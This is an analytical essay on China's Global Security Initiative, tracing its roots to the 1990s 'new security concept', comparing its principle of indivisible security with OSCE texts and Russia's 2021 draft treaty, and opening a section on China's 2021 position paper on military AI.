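# China's Global Security Initiative and Emerging Technology

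## What the Global Security Initiative is

The Global Security Initiative (GSI) is China's programme for international security. President Xi Jinping announced it on 21 April 2022, and the Foreign Ministry set out its contents in a concept paper on 21 February 2023. It is a statement of policy, not a treaty. Its central principle is that no state should make itself safer at the expense of another's security. Chinese officials contrast the initiative with "bloc confrontation", their term for rivalry organised through alliances or closed groups of states, usually those led by the United States. Most of the programme concerns traditional security issues such as peacekeeping, nuclear weapons and regional wars. A smaller part deals with artificial intelligence (AI), biosecurity, cyberspace and outer space.

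### Origins

Very little of this was new in 2022. China proposed a "new security concept" to the countries of the Asia-Pacific in 1996, and *China's Position Paper on the New Security Concept* (2002), from its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, summarized the concept as mutual trust, mutual benefit, equality and coordination. States were to drop Cold War habits, negotiate over disputed borders, stay out of one another's internal affairs, and treat terrorism and transnational crime as security problems alongside invasion. Darbey (2025), writing for an Indian defence institute, traces the GSI's commitment to sovereignty back further, to the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which China and India wrote into their 1954 agreement on trade with Tibet.

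The 2002 paper differs from its successor by including, among several forms that security cooperation could take, a multilateral mechanism "of relatively strong binding force". The GSI has no such mechanism.

Xi called for "common, comprehensive, cooperative and sustainable" security in *New Asian Security Concept For New Progress in Security Cooperation* (2014), a speech in Shanghai to the Conference on Interaction and Confidence Building Measures in Asia (CICA), a group of Asian states. Xinhua's *China's Xi proposes security concept for Asia* (2014) presented this as a plan for Asia. In 2022, Xi used the same four adjectives in the Global Security Initiative, a proposal for the whole world.

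The GSI also has a domestic source. In April 2014 Xi launched a "comprehensive national security concept", which puts the safety of Communist Party rule first. Greitens, Kardon and Waltz (2025) report in *A New World Cop on the Beat*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that Chinese scholars often describe the GSI as the outward extension of that concept. This helps explain why so much of the work done in the GSI's name falls to police ministries rather than the army.

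Two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Xi (2022) announced the initiative in *Rising to Challenges and Building a Bright Future Through Cooperation*, a speech to the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference in China. The initiative took up a small part of the speech, which was mostly about the pandemic, the economy and Asian unity. One long sentence contains all six of its commitments, along with complaints about the "Cold War mentality", unilateral sanctions and "long-arm jurisdiction", meaning the use of one country's laws against people and firms abroad. Foreign diplomats then spent months asking what the initiative was. Foreign Minister Qin Gang gave the official answer when he released the concept paper at a forum in Beijing in February 2023.

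### The six commitments

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), assigns each commitment a role in the whole:

1. Follow the 2014 formula. Every state's security counts, threats other than war count too, states get security by talking, and development removes the causes of conflict. This is the "conceptual guidance".
2. Respect the sovereignty and territorial integrity of all countries, and keep out of their internal affairs. This is the "basic premise".
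3. Abide by the purposes and principles of the UN Charter. This is the "primary benchmark".
4. Take the legitimate security concerns of all countries seriously. This is an "important principle", and the ministry ties it to the idea of indivisible security.
5. Settle disputes between countries through dialogue and consultation. The English text calls this a "must choice", meaning the only road open.
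6. Maintain security in both traditional and non-traditional domains, so against disease, cyberattack, terrorism and climate change as well as armies. This is an "inherent requirement".

The labels on the six commitments don't set an order of priority, though they look like a ranking. The ministry calls the six an organic whole and gives no rule for resolving conflicts between them, for example when one state's "legitimate concern" is another state's free choice of allies. The paper also doesn't specify who decides which concerns are legitimate.

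### Twenty priorities

The longest part of the paper lists twenty fields in which China offers to cooperate. *China's Global Security Initiative at Two* (Fravel, 2024) sorts them into traditional security, regional problems and non-traditional security. The regional entries cover Asia, the Middle East, Africa, Latin America and the Pacific islands. Europe has no entry, although China published the paper a year into the largest European war since 1945. The paper mentions Ukraine under "hotspots". Five of the twenty fields directly concern technology.

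| Priority | Field | What China proposes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | Counter-terrorism | UN coordination, more resources for developing countries, study of how new technology affects the field |
| 13 | Information security | Global rules on digital governance |
| 14 | Biosecurity | Voluntary codes for scientists, safer laboratories |
| 15 | AI and other emerging technologies | An international mechanism with broad participation |
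| 16 | Outer space | Peaceful use by all, no weapons, a legal instrument on arms control |

Priority 12 mentions technology only in its last sentence, which calls for more study of emerging technologies and more response to them. The rest is about authority, with China wanting the UN at the centre and states to act against the groups that the Security Council has designated. This gives weight to a body where China holds a veto. The ministry also opposes linking terrorism with any particular ethnic group or religion. That position is hard to reconcile with China's security diplomacy in Central Asia, which Greitens and colleagues describe as driven by fear of the "three evils" of terrorism, separatism and extremism, centred on the Uyghur Muslim minority.

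On outer space (priority 16), China wants a binding treaty, which is more than it asks for in any other technological field. China and Russia submitted a draft to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva in 2008 and revised it in 2014. It would ban placing weapons in space and the threat or use of force against objects there. China's State Council Information Office, in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), still calls a negotiated treaty the fundamental solution, and objects to space alliances and to commercial space firms' involvement in other countries' wars. According to the same chapter, China is developing its own Aerospace Force to protect its assets and secure its access to space. Beijing calls this defensive, and other space powers describe their own forces in much the same way, which helps explain both why a treaty would be useful and why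 none has been agreed.

### Platforms

Ekman found the last and shortest part of the concept paper the most interesting because it shows what China meant to do. That part lists five items. The first is the UN. The second is a set of regional bodies, including CICA, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (a security grouping of China, Russia, India, Iran and several Central Asian states) and BRICS (a group of large emerging economies that began with Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). The third is high-level conferences on the GSI, none of which China had held by May 2024. The fourth is a group of forums that China hosts or helped to create. The fifth is a promise of new platforms on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity, biosecurity and emerging technologies, along with 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries. Fravel points out that the United States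 belongs to none of the listed organisations except the UN.

Regional bodies have disappointed Beijing. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation left the GSI out of its 2022 and 2023 summit declarations, probably because India would not endorse it, and the BRICS summit statement of August 2023 also omitted it. China has done better with forums where nobody has to agree on a text. The military one is the Beijing Xiangshan Forum, which the Defence Ministry hosts. Feng and Shen (2026), in *Global delegates gather for Beijing Xiangshan Forum*, counted official delegations from nearly 100 countries, regions and international organisations at its September 2026 session, where military technology was among the topics.

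The larger event, the Global Public Security Cooperation Forum in the port of Lianyungang, is for police. It began in 2015 as a meeting of twelve Eurasian countries about protecting a rail corridor and had nearly lapsed by 2021. The Ministry of Public Security revived it under the GSI's banner. According to Xinhua's *Conference spotlights unity in security governance to bolster global stability* (2026), organisers invited more than 2,100 people from 139 countries, regions and international organisations to the September 2026 conference. More than 100 companies exhibited there, up from 45 at the first such fair in 2024. One product was an AI-powered drone that locks onto a fugitive, a stray animal or another drone and drops a net.

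The forum also publishes an index of public security. Its 2026 edition scores 62 countries on public order, counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and road safety, according to the *Legal Daily* article *倡导践行真正多边主义 深化全球公共安全合作* (2026). Ten countries scored above 80, including China, Belarus, Turkmenistan, Norway and Singapore. The index measures order but not how governments achieve it, which fits the argument by Greitens and colleagues that China is exporting an idea of security in which the safety of the regime and the safety of the public are hard to tell apart. Over three years, they counted 321 interactions, at 227 events, between foreign counterparts and the heads (and some deputies) of China's internal security agencies. In 2023 the minister of public security alone had at least 40 such engagements, while the army conducted or hosted about 25 senior visits.

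### What kind of text it is

No state can join the GSI. It has no accession process, no document to sign and no secretariat. China has not even offered a non-binding memorandum like the one more than 140 states signed for the Belt and Road Initiative, its infrastructure programme. The concept paper creates no obligations to verify or enforce. Its verbs are "support", "encourage", "call on" and "stand ready to". States may take up one or more fields of cooperation, and the list of fields is explicitly open-ended. The only promise with a number is the 5,000 training places, which is modest given that the public security minister announced plans at Lianyungang in 2024 to train 3,000 foreign police officers within a year.

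Several of the GSI's priorities refer to treaties that bind their parties, including the Biological Weapons Convention and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but those duties predate the GSI and do not depend on it. No government, including China's, can breach the GSI in the way it can breach a treaty. One has to look at what China does elsewhere to see what the doctrine means in practice.

The GSI has no members, so Chinese officials count supporters instead. In February 2023 they counted over 80 countries and regional organisations. Chen (2024), in *Address by Vice Foreign Minister Chen Xiaodong at the Launching Ceremony*, put the figure at more than 100, with mentions in over 90 joint documents. CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster, claims more than 130 countries and organisations and more than 140 documents by the end of 2025. China has published neither a complete list of supporters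 nor its criteria for counting them. In 2024, Fravel checked forty states in the regional bodies that China was courting and found that seventeen had endorsed the GSI in a joint document with China and twenty-three had not. Indonesia "takes note" of it, Thailand and the Philippines would only explore cooperation, and Nepal declined outright because of its policy of non-alignment. A year later, Greitens and colleagues looked for any public expression of support and found it from 113 countries. The two results are compatible because more governments will speak well of the GSI than will endorse it in writing, and neither step commits them to anything.

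### What it is for

When Qin released the paper, he said that the world faces security dilemmas of a new order and needs a path of "dialogue over confrontation, partnership over alliance and win-win over zero-sum", according to a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Qin Gang Delivers Keynote Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (2023). He said that the GSI aims at the root causes of conflict, targets no country and excludes none, and that China will never seek hegemony or a sphere of influence. Yet he also complained of escalating "external suppression and containment" of China, which suggests that he blamed particular countries for the tension.

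The success Chinese officials cite most is the March 2023 agreement in which Saudi Arabia and Iran restored relations. China hosted the final talks, but its role looks smaller in Fravel's chronology, because Iraq had mediated from 2021 until the summer of 2022 and China stepped in that December.

Alice Ekman of the EU Institute for Security Studies (EUISS) gave one of the first outside assessments of the GSI in the brief *When the process matters more than the content*, written within weeks of the concept paper. She thought the GSI's priorities were too broad to help against any of the threats they name. But she warned against dismissing it as empty, because its content was never Beijing's main concern. The GSI is a label under which China can run forums, funds, training courses and UN initiatives, enlarge its circle of friendly governments, and work towards a security order that the West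 does not lead, with non-interference as its first norm. Much of what she forecast has happened, above all the forums and the police training. She also forecast a "group of friends" of the GSI at the UN, which had not formed by the time Fravel wrote in May 2024.

Fravel reaches a similar view by a different route. He shows that most of the six commitments come directly from the new security concept of the 1990s, and that what changed is China's strength to act on them. He thinks the vagueness is deliberate, because a broad text offers something to every government, lets China relabel existing diplomacy, and can never really fail. The precise parts are the objections to American alliances and sanctions. The concept paper itself is restrained in making them, but Fravel reads it together with *U.S. Hegemony and Its Perils*, a tract that Chinese official channels published the day before. He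 also sees a risk that other governments will keep their distance if they conclude that "common security" is a front for balancing against Washington. In a 2023 survey of Southeast Asian opinion, 44 per cent of respondents had little or no confidence that the GSI would benefit the region, while 27 per cent were confident.

The evidence favours Ekman's view that the Global Security Initiative is more than propaganda and that China uses it to organise real activity, at least in policing. The evidence is much thinner for AI, biotechnology and the other technological priorities, where the concept paper mostly lists positions that China had already taken.

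### Its standing since 2023

China wrote the GSI into its Foreign Relations Law in 2023. In July 2024 the Foreign Ministry's think tank, the China Institute of International Studies, opened a centre for GSI studies and issued a first report on the initiative's implementation. A report on the state of global security came out in April 2026 for the GSI's fourth anniversary. CGTN's *Report stresses unity as tensions challenge global security landscape* (2026) describes that report's themes as instability caused by "hegemonism" and growing cooperation in the Global South.

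The State Council Information Office's November 2025 white paper on arms control, which restates China's demand for a space treaty, is the most useful official text for judging China on technology. A white paper sets out government policy but has no force of law. This one covers nuclear, biological, chemical and conventional weapons, with one full chapter on outer space, cyberspace and military AI and another on non-proliferation and the peaceful use of technology. It lists "actively promoting" the GSI among the foundations of China's arms control policy, directly after Xi's broader slogan of a "community with a shared future for humanity". Unlike the concept paper, it also states positions on particular weapons and negotiations.

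The GSI's doctrine has not changed. In August 2026 the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, published an exposition by Fu Xiaoqiang, *四大全球倡议为动荡世界照亮前行之路* (2026) ("Four global initiatives light the way for a turbulent world"), which gives the same six commitments the same roles. But the GSI is now one of four "global initiatives", alongside those on development (2021), civilisation (March 2023) and governance (September 2025). Party theorists treat the four as equals under the "shared future" slogan, whereas Jamestown's *Beijing's Latest Global Leadership Bid* describes the newest, the Global Governance Initiative, as a framework over the other three. Officials do sometimes use it that way. Foreign Minister Wang Yi included the 2014 security formula in his speech to a forum on the governance initiative in October 2026, and asked for an AI governance structure "based on general consensus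 soon", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat says Global Governance Initiative increasingly relevant* (2026).

### The UN bodies that matter

China insists that security rules belong at the UN, where several bodies deal with security under very different procedures. The Security Council can bind all states, but any of its five permanent members, including China, can veto a decision. The General Assembly gives every state one vote, but its resolutions on security are recommendations. Draft resolutions on disarmament, including those on military AI, go first to the Assembly's First Committee, which votes on them each autumn before the full Assembly does.

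Other forums work by consensus, so one state can block a decision. These include the Conference on Disarmament, where the space treaty has been stuck since 2008, and the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose parties discuss autonomous weapons through a group of governmental experts in Geneva. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. For cyberspace, states have moved from temporary expert and working groups to a permanent body, the Global Mechanism. UNIDIR's *Cyber Stability Conference 2026* dates its launch to 2026. A recorded vote in the First Committee shows outsiders where China stands. Positions are harder to see in a consensus body, because a government can praise the goal and still hold out over the wording for years.

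## Indivisible security and the rejection of military blocs

The GSI's central principle, the "indivisibility of security", came from Europe. Diplomats from both sides of the Cold War agreed on the phrase in 1975, and over the next 35 years their governments worked out what it committed them to in documents that Moscow and Washington both approved. China took no part in those talks. It added the principle to its own doctrine in 2022, after Russia had used it to argue against NATO, the US-led military alliance. The later European texts paired the duty not to gain security at another state's expense with each state's right to choose its allies, but the GSI includes only the duty.

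### From Helsinki to Astana

Thirty-five states, including the Soviet Union, the United States and Canada, concluded the *Final Act* (1975) of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE) in Helsinki. Its preamble refers to the "indivisibility of security in Europe" but does not define it. The substance is in the ten principles that follow. Principle I includes the right to join a treaty of alliance, to stay out of one, or to be neutral. Principle II bans the threat or use of force and adds that "no consideration may be invoked" to justify it. The participants agreed to interpret each principle in light of the others, so in theory no government could cite one in isolation against the rest.

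The two blocs wanted different things from the principle of indivisible security. Graef and Kühn (2022), in *A Letter from Moscow*, an essay on the principle's history, report that for Western governments it meant above all that human rights applied inside the Eastern bloc too. The Soviet Union contested this and stressed sovereign equality and non-intervention. States had a formal right to choose their alliances, but using it was unthinkable while Europe was split into two armed camps. The wording that China now favours dates from 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up, when the CSCE states first promised not to strengthen their security at the expense of others.

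By 1999 the conference had become the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), and its leaders signed the *Charter for European Security* (1999) in Istanbul. Paragraph 8 affirms every state's equal right to security, its right "to be free to choose or change its security arrangements, including treaties of alliance", and its right to neutrality. The signatories promise to respect these rights in others and not to strengthen their own security at others' expense. The paragraph also rules out spheres of influence anywhere in the OSCE area.

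Leaders of 56 states repeated this almost word for word in the OSCE's *Astana Commemorative Declaration* (2010). They added that they would keep only the forces they needed, taking into account "the legitimate security concerns of other States". The GSI's best-known phrase therefore appeared in a European text twelve years before Xi's speech. The leaders also declared that human rights commitments "do not belong exclusively to the internal affairs of the State concerned", which is close to the opposite of the GSI's commitment to non-interference.

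### Russia's reading

In December 2021 Russia sent the United States and NATO two draft agreements. The draft with the United States, which Russia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Treaty between The United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2021), is based on "indivisible, equal and undiminished security". Article 1 would bar each side from taking security measures, alone or within an alliance, that could undermine the other's "core security interests". Article 4 would require the United States to stop NATO from expanding eastward and to refuse membership to former Soviet states.

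Article 5 goes furthest. It would bar each side from deploying forces anywhere outside its own national territory where the other side could perceive them as a threat. Whether a deployment counts as a threat depends on the complaining state's own perception, and the exception for national territory would have covered Russian troops massing on Russian soil beside Ukraine. The preamble cites the Istanbul charter, but the draft does not mention the right to choose alliances.

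On 26 January 2022, NATO and the United States replied to Russia's demand for security guarantees. A Spanish newspaper obtained the replies, and translations appear in MEMRI's *Confidential NATO, U.S. Responses To Russian Demand For Security Guarantees* (2022). NATO stood by its open-door policy for new members. The United States offered to discuss how each side interpreted indivisible security, but held that the concept was one of many OSCE commitments and could not be treated separately from the others.

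Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov answered with a letter to Western foreign ministers, published on 1 February. A German journal printed it as *Die westlichen Länder nehmen sich nur die für sie passenden Elemente heraus* (2022) ("The Western countries pick out only the elements that suit them"). He argued that the Istanbul charter "directly conditions" the right to choose alliances on the duty not to harm others' security, and that Western governments quote the right but leave out the duty. The charter also says that states may choose their security arrangements "as they evolve". Lavrov took this to mean that alliances had to give up deterrence and merge into a collective European system, though the phrase gives that reading little support.

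The charter's text does not fully support either side. It states the right and the duty in separate sentences, and neither expressly limits the other. But it is hard to see what purpose the duty serves if it never restrains which allies states choose or what they do with them. Graef and Kühn think Lavrov had a point here, but that Moscow is also selective, since it leaves out human rights and the ban on the use of force.

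Interfax's *Lavrov describes replies to Russia's request regarding indivisible security interpretation as unsatisfactory* (2022) reports that Lavrov received two short replies, from NATO's secretary general and the EU's foreign policy chief, and dismissed both. Russia invaded Ukraine ten days after that report.

### How the principle reached the GSI

On 4 February 2022, three days after Lavrov's letter became public, Vladimir Putin was in Beijing for the opening of the Winter Olympics. He and Xi issued the *Russia-China Joint Statement on International Relations* (2022), which extends the principle from Europe to the world. They wrote that no state should ensure its security at the expense of others. They opposed further enlargement of NATO, "closed bloc structures" in the Asia-Pacific, and AUKUS, the security partnership under which Australia is to get nuclear-powered submarines from Britain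 and the United States. China declared its support for Russia's proposed security guarantees in Europe, and Russia affirmed that Taiwan is part of China.

Xi announced the GSI eleven weeks later. In the concept paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs kept the duty in almost the same words as in 1992, but included no right to choose alliances or remain neutral. The closest provision is a right to choose "social systems and development paths", which concerns how a country governs itself rather than whom it sides with.

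| Text | Duty not to gain security at others' expense | Right to choose alliances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helsinki, 1975 | No | Yes |
| Istanbul, 1999 | Yes | Yes |
| Astana, 2010 | Yes | Yes |
| Russia's draft treaty with the United States, 2021 | Yes, in a stricter form | No; closes NATO to former Soviet states |
| China-Russia statement, 2022 | Yes | No; opposes NATO enlargement |
| GSI concept paper, 2023 | Yes | No; rejects "bloc confrontation" |

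A defender of the GSI could argue, perhaps rightly, that the paper did not need to state the freedom to choose allies because it follows from sovereign equality, which the paper upholds. But the ministry explicitly states that bloc confrontation contradicts the spirit of the UN Charter and that states must reject it. The paper does not mention that Article 51 of the Charter recognises a right of collective self-defence, which is the legal basis of most alliances.

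### The four pairs

In European usage, indivisibility mainly describes how one state's security depends on another's. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs applies the word to four pairs: individual and common security, traditional and non-traditional security, security rights and security obligations, and security and development.

**Individual and common security** extends the European idea to the whole world. The OSCE states made their promises to one another, within a region with regular meetings and agreed military inspections. The GSI has no such arrangements. Chinese scholars also use this pair of ideas to argue against alliances. A 2022 essay translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, criticizes the United States for limiting common security to "like-minded" allies instead of including everyone.

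The pairing of **traditional and non-traditional security** has precedents in the OSCE. The Istanbul charter already covers terrorism, organised crime and environmental damage, and the Astana declaration adds cyber threats. The OSCE's concept of comprehensive security also includes human rights, which the Chinese pair leaves out, though the Chinese pair covers more fields. Chen Xiangyang, Dong Chunling and Han Liqun of CICIR, a leading state think tank, argue in *Deep Comprehension of the Global Security Initiative* (2022) that some countries' pursuit of absolute security has unbalanced the world's security arrangements in economics, science, technology and information as well as in military affairs. The essay translated by CSIS adds biology, space and artificial intelligence. This broad scope allows China to object to a technology policy on the same grounds as a missile base.

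The Istanbul charter sets out both security rights and security obligations, and the rights include alliance and neutrality. The concept paper has a clear obligation to take the reasonable concerns of others into account, but it has no comparable list of rights and offers little more than the statement that states are "equal in terms of security interests". The wording resembles that of Lavrov's letter, which he ends by asking about the "interconnection of rights and obligations". There is no proof that the Chinese drafters borrowed from the letter, but they used similar wording to similar effect, as a reminder to states with allies that their freedom has limits.

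The link between **security and development** also has a European counterpart. The leaders at Istanbul treated economic trouble as a danger to security, and their remedies were market economies, democratic institutions and the rule of law. In the Chinese version, development itself is the remedy, with no political conditions. On this view, a state that holds back another's development also damages the other's security, and Beijing argues this about export controls on chips.

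Most of this comes from the domestic security doctrine behind the GSI. The essay translated by CSIS traces the GSI to a November 2021 resolution in which the Communist Party told officials to coordinate five pairs of goals, including development with security, traditional with non-traditional security, and China's own security with the common security of the world. Rights and obligations are not among the five pairs, which makes the resemblance to Lavrov's letter slightly more notable.

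### The argument against alliances

The case starts from the security dilemma, a term that the political scientist John Herz coined in 1950. When one state builds up its defences, a neighbour that cannot be sure they are only defences builds up its own, and both end up less safe although neither wanted a fight. Tracking People's Daily's *The 'New Security Theory' of Xi's Global Security Initiative* translates an article in which *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, presents the GSI as a "timely and profound response" to this problem. The translator added that whether this account matches Chinese actions is "another matter altogether".

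The concept paper rejects bloc confrontation without arguing the point at any length. The argument has to be pieced together from the Chinese scholars, and it runs roughly like this:

1. A state can be safe without feeling safe. The essay translated by CSIS distinguishes objective security from a "sense of security", and warns that minor disturbances can set off severe risks in a country that lacks the second.
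2. Governments cannot read one another's intentions, so they look at forces. Defences on one side of a border reduce the sense of security on the other, even when nobody plans an attack.
3. An alliance makes this worse, because it pools the forces of several states and draws a line between members and everyone else. According to the same essay, the members then seek absolute security for themselves and deal with outsiders from a "position of strength".
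4. The outsider complains and nobody listens. The scholars at CICIR write that when the reasonable needs of the weaker party go unmet for long enough, "extreme behaviors" easily follow.
5. The outsider arms itself or strikes first, the allies respond, and everyone is in more danger than before the alliance existed.

On this view alliances produce the insecurity that they are supposed to cure, and the remedy is an arrangement that includes all states and settles disputes by talking. China's State Council Information Office applied the argument to Asia in its 2025 white paper. It accused "a certain country" of seeking absolute strategic superiority, provoking bloc confrontation, strengthening its alliances in the Asia-Pacific and stationing intermediate-range missiles there. (Chinese texts on military AI make a similar charge, with the phrase "absolute military advantage".)

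The security dilemma is real, and much Western scholarship also starts from it. But it is weak grounds for rejecting alliances in general, because it arises between states that want only to be safe. If a state's neighbour intends to attack, the state's fear is justified, and giving up its alliance makes war more likely. An alliance may also let its smaller members keep fewer weapons of their own.

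Insecurity can also cause alliances to grow. According to Graef and Kühn, Russia lacked the economic and cultural pull to attract its neighbours and tried to coerce them instead, which pushed them towards NATO.

Chinese officials also do not apply their reasoning about military forces to China's own. China's State Council Information Office writes, "A stronger Chinese military always adds strength to the world's peaceful forces". A neighbour in a security dilemma cannot take this on trust. China itself has had a mutual defence treaty with North Korea since 1961.

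### Who judges a legitimate concern

Suppose a small state, A, has a large neighbour, B. B keeps 50,000 troops near their border and holds exercises there every summer. A fears an invasion and joins an alliance with C, a distant power, which sends A 5,000 soldiers and a long-range radar. B announces that the soldiers and radar threaten it.

Both A and B can accurately quote the concept paper to support their case. A can argue that B's troops make B safer at A's expense, that A's fear is a legitimate concern which B has "persistently ignored", and that A's sovereignty includes its foreign policy. B can argue that the alliance makes A safer at B's expense, that A and C should have taken B's reasonable concerns into account, and that the paper rejects bloc confrontation. The facts do not settle the dispute either, since A and B could agree on exactly which troops and radar are deployed and still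 disagree about their purpose.

The ministry refers to "legitimate and reasonable" concerns, which implies that some concerns are neither, but it gives no test for telling them apart and does not say who would judge. It prescribes dialogue and consultation without a timetable or a rule for what happens if the talks fail. It also does not say whether A may join the alliance during the talks. In practice, this omission may matter most, because a large state can keep talking for years.

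The same dispute would go differently under the other texts. Under the Istanbul charter, A may join. B can complain in the OSCE but cannot claim A as part of its sphere of influence, and under the Final Act B cannot use force whatever its grievance. Again, no one can rule on the dispute, since the OSCE decides by consensus and B could block any finding against itself. But the charter starts from A's right to choose. Under Russia's 2021 draft treaty, if C were the United States, B's perception of a threat would be enough to keep C's soldiers out. The concept paper falls somewhere between the two, and its language about blocs moves it closer to B's position.

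China's foreign ministry places only the UN at the centre of global security, but a permanent member of the Security Council can veto any resolution on a dispute in which it is involved. *Security Without Institutions*, a June 2026 brief from the Stockholm institute ISDP, reflects this gap in its title. It describes the GSI as an approach built on principles, chiefly sovereignty, regime stability and opposition to bloc politics, and calls the GSI's version of indivisible security "Beijing's interpretation" of the idea.

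### Ukraine and territorial integrity

The GSI's commitments to territorial integrity and to legitimate security concerns conflict in the war in Ukraine. Russia violated Ukraine's territorial integrity by seizing its land, but also said that NATO threatened Russian security.

In May 2022, scholars at CICIR wrote that NATO under American leadership had ignored indivisible security, "blindly pursued eastward expansion" and violated Europe's security arrangements, and that this had produced the crisis. They did not accuse Russia of any violation, although the arrangements they invoke include every state's right to choose its alliances and a ban on force that allows no excuse.

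The best reply on China's behalf is that explaining a war is different from excusing it. Many people in the West think both that NATO's enlargement was unwise and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine was illegal. The GSI also gives grounds for condemning the invasion, since its third commitment is to the UN Charter, which bans aggression, and its fifth holds that war is not a fundamental solution. The essay translated by CSIS lists "armed invasions" among the ways states that feel insecure drag a region into a security dilemma.

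But a government that applied the doctrine even-handedly would have to apply both halves to Ukraine. In February 2022 China backed Russia's demands for security guarantees. A year later, three days after the concept paper came out, China published a twelve-point proposal for a ceasefire and peace talks. The concept paper calls for settling "the Ukraine crisis" through dialogue and assigns no responsibility for it. These texts suggest that China treats territorial integrity as a general rule and Russia's security concerns as the matter to be negotiated.

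### The South China Sea and Taiwan

China's neighbours can invoke the principle against it. China Brief's *The Global Security Initiative* (2023), by John Van Oudenaren, notes that the concept paper calls for handling maritime differences properly but never acknowledges China's disputes in the East and South China Seas. China has built military bases, which it calls defensive, on reefs that the Philippines and Vietnam also claim. Both countries are entitled to say that these bases make China more secure at their expense.

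The Philippines took its dispute with China to arbitration under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and in 2016 the tribunal found that China's claim to historic rights across most of the South China Sea had no legal basis. China refused to take part and rejected the ruling. It argues that the dispute was really about sovereignty and sea boundaries, that the tribunal had no authority over sovereignty, and that China had formally excluded boundary disputes from compulsory arbitration in 2006. The tribunal rejected most of the objections to its jurisdiction. China wants to settle such disputes in direct talks with each claimant. Whatever the legal merits, direct talks favor the stronger party, and China's preference for them fits a doctrine that provides for consultation but not adjudication.

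Beijing holds that the principle does not apply to Taiwan, because indivisible security governs relations between countries and China regards Taiwan as a province. On this view, arms sales to the island are interference in China's internal affairs, and the island's own fears of invasion carry no weight under the GSI. The argument is consistent, but it depends on China's own decision about what counts as a country. It also fails to address the security of Japan and the Philippines, which are undoubtedly countries and would be close to any war over Taiwan.

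### The charge that it is a veto

Critics say that indivisible security, as Russia and China use it, gives large states a veto over small states' alliances. Graef and Kühn have some sympathy for Lavrov's complaint, but call the Western view that Moscow was demanding a veto over NATO enlargement "exactly right". *Contested Interpretations of the Indivisibility of Security* (2022), from the Polish foreign-policy institute PISM, describes Lavrov's letter as part of an attempt to revise the European security system and shift the blame for the crisis onto NATO. China Brief argues more generally that authoritarian great powers usually invoke the principle to defend what they call their core interests.

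Chinese scholars respond that indivisible security protects weak states. Scholars at CICIR describe a world in which strong countries make themselves safer by making others less secure, and ignore weaker countries' concerns. The principle is formally equal, since any state may raise a concern, but states differ in what they can do when a concern goes unmet. A large state can mass troops or cut off trade, while a small state can do little alone and usually seeks a powerful ally, which the GSI discourages.

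The charge has a limit, though, because the duty in the Istanbul charter has no effect if states can ignore outsiders' concerns entirely. Graef and Kühn argue that indivisible security became a reality after the Cold War only for the West, and that Europe divided again as a result. They wanted a new conference to negotiate military restraint on both sides, with the ban on force not open to negotiation.

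In January 2022, in a reply that MEMRI reproduces, the United States offered to discuss measures of this kind. One would let Russia confirm that US missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland held no Tomahawk cruise missiles, in return for similar openness at two Russian missile bases. Another was a mutual commitment not to station offensive ground-launched missiles or permanent combat forces in Ukraine. Such measures address another state's fears and leave its neighbours free to choose their allies. They require named sites, inspections and reciprocity. The concept paper contains no such measures, and China could add them by making the doctrine more specific, without giving up any of its substance.

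### Recent readings

Western analysts were still divided in 2025 over whether the GSI is order-building or propaganda, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Recent Developments Underscore Beijing's Global Security Ambitions*. IGSS, a research group at an Indonesian university, cites 2025 studies by Dian and Menegazzi and by Tudoroiu for the view that Beijing is promoting an alternative approach to global security problems.

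China's opposition to alliances may have wider appeal now than it did in 2022. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, expects the uncertainty of Donald Trump's second term to give China a ready audience, above all in the Global South. One obstacle is the fear of being drawn into the rivalry between China and the United States. Fulcrum's *China's Global Security Initiative*, which defends the GSI as "not about picking sides", cites 2023 survey figures from Southeast Asia. Among respondents with concerns about the initiative, 33.1 per cent feared it would worsen tensions between the two powers, and 32.9 per cent feared it would force Southeast Asian states to choose between them.

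## China's position on military AI and autonomous weapons

Priority 15 of the concept paper covers artificial intelligence but contains almost nothing about weapons. In two sentences, the Foreign Ministry offers to discuss AI security with other countries, promote an international mechanism open to all of them, and develop rules by broad consensus. For details, the ministry refers to China's earlier position papers on the military uses of AI (December 2021) and on AI ethics (November 2022). China's demands about weapons are in the 2021 paper and in working papers it has submitted since 2018 to the CCW, the Geneva forum on conventional weapons.

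### The 2021 position paper

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) came out four months before Xi announced the GSI, and already contains his 2014 security formula. It has eight headings:

1. **Strategic security.** Countries, "especially major countries", should develop military AI prudently and refrain from seeking "absolute military advantage". The dangers the ministry has in mind are miscalculation, mistrust, escalation and damage to the strategic balance.
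2. **Military policies.** Countries may build advanced weapons for legitimate defence. They must never use military AI to start a war or pursue hegemony, and the ministry opposes using an advantage in AI to undermine another country's sovereignty and territorial security.
3. **Law and ethics.** New weapons must comply with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight. Countries should also try to reduce collateral casualties and prevent misuse.
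4. **Technological security.** "Relevant weapon systems" must be under human control, and countries must make efforts to ensure that humans can suspend them at any time. They should also restrict the military use of AI data.
5. **Research and development.** Countries should show more self-restraint, build human-machine interaction into a weapon's whole life cycle, train its operators, and treat a human as finally responsible for what it does.
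6. **Risk management.** Countries should regulate military AI by tiers and categories, avoid premature use of technologies that may have serious consequences, and limit proliferation.
7. **Rule-making.** Governments should consult one another, companies and researchers, and work towards a universal international regime.
8. **International cooperation.** Developed countries should help developing ones to govern AI, and nobody should draw ideological lines or overstretch the idea of national security. (The ministry adds a demand to remove technology barriers, which belongs to its wider quarrel over export controls.)

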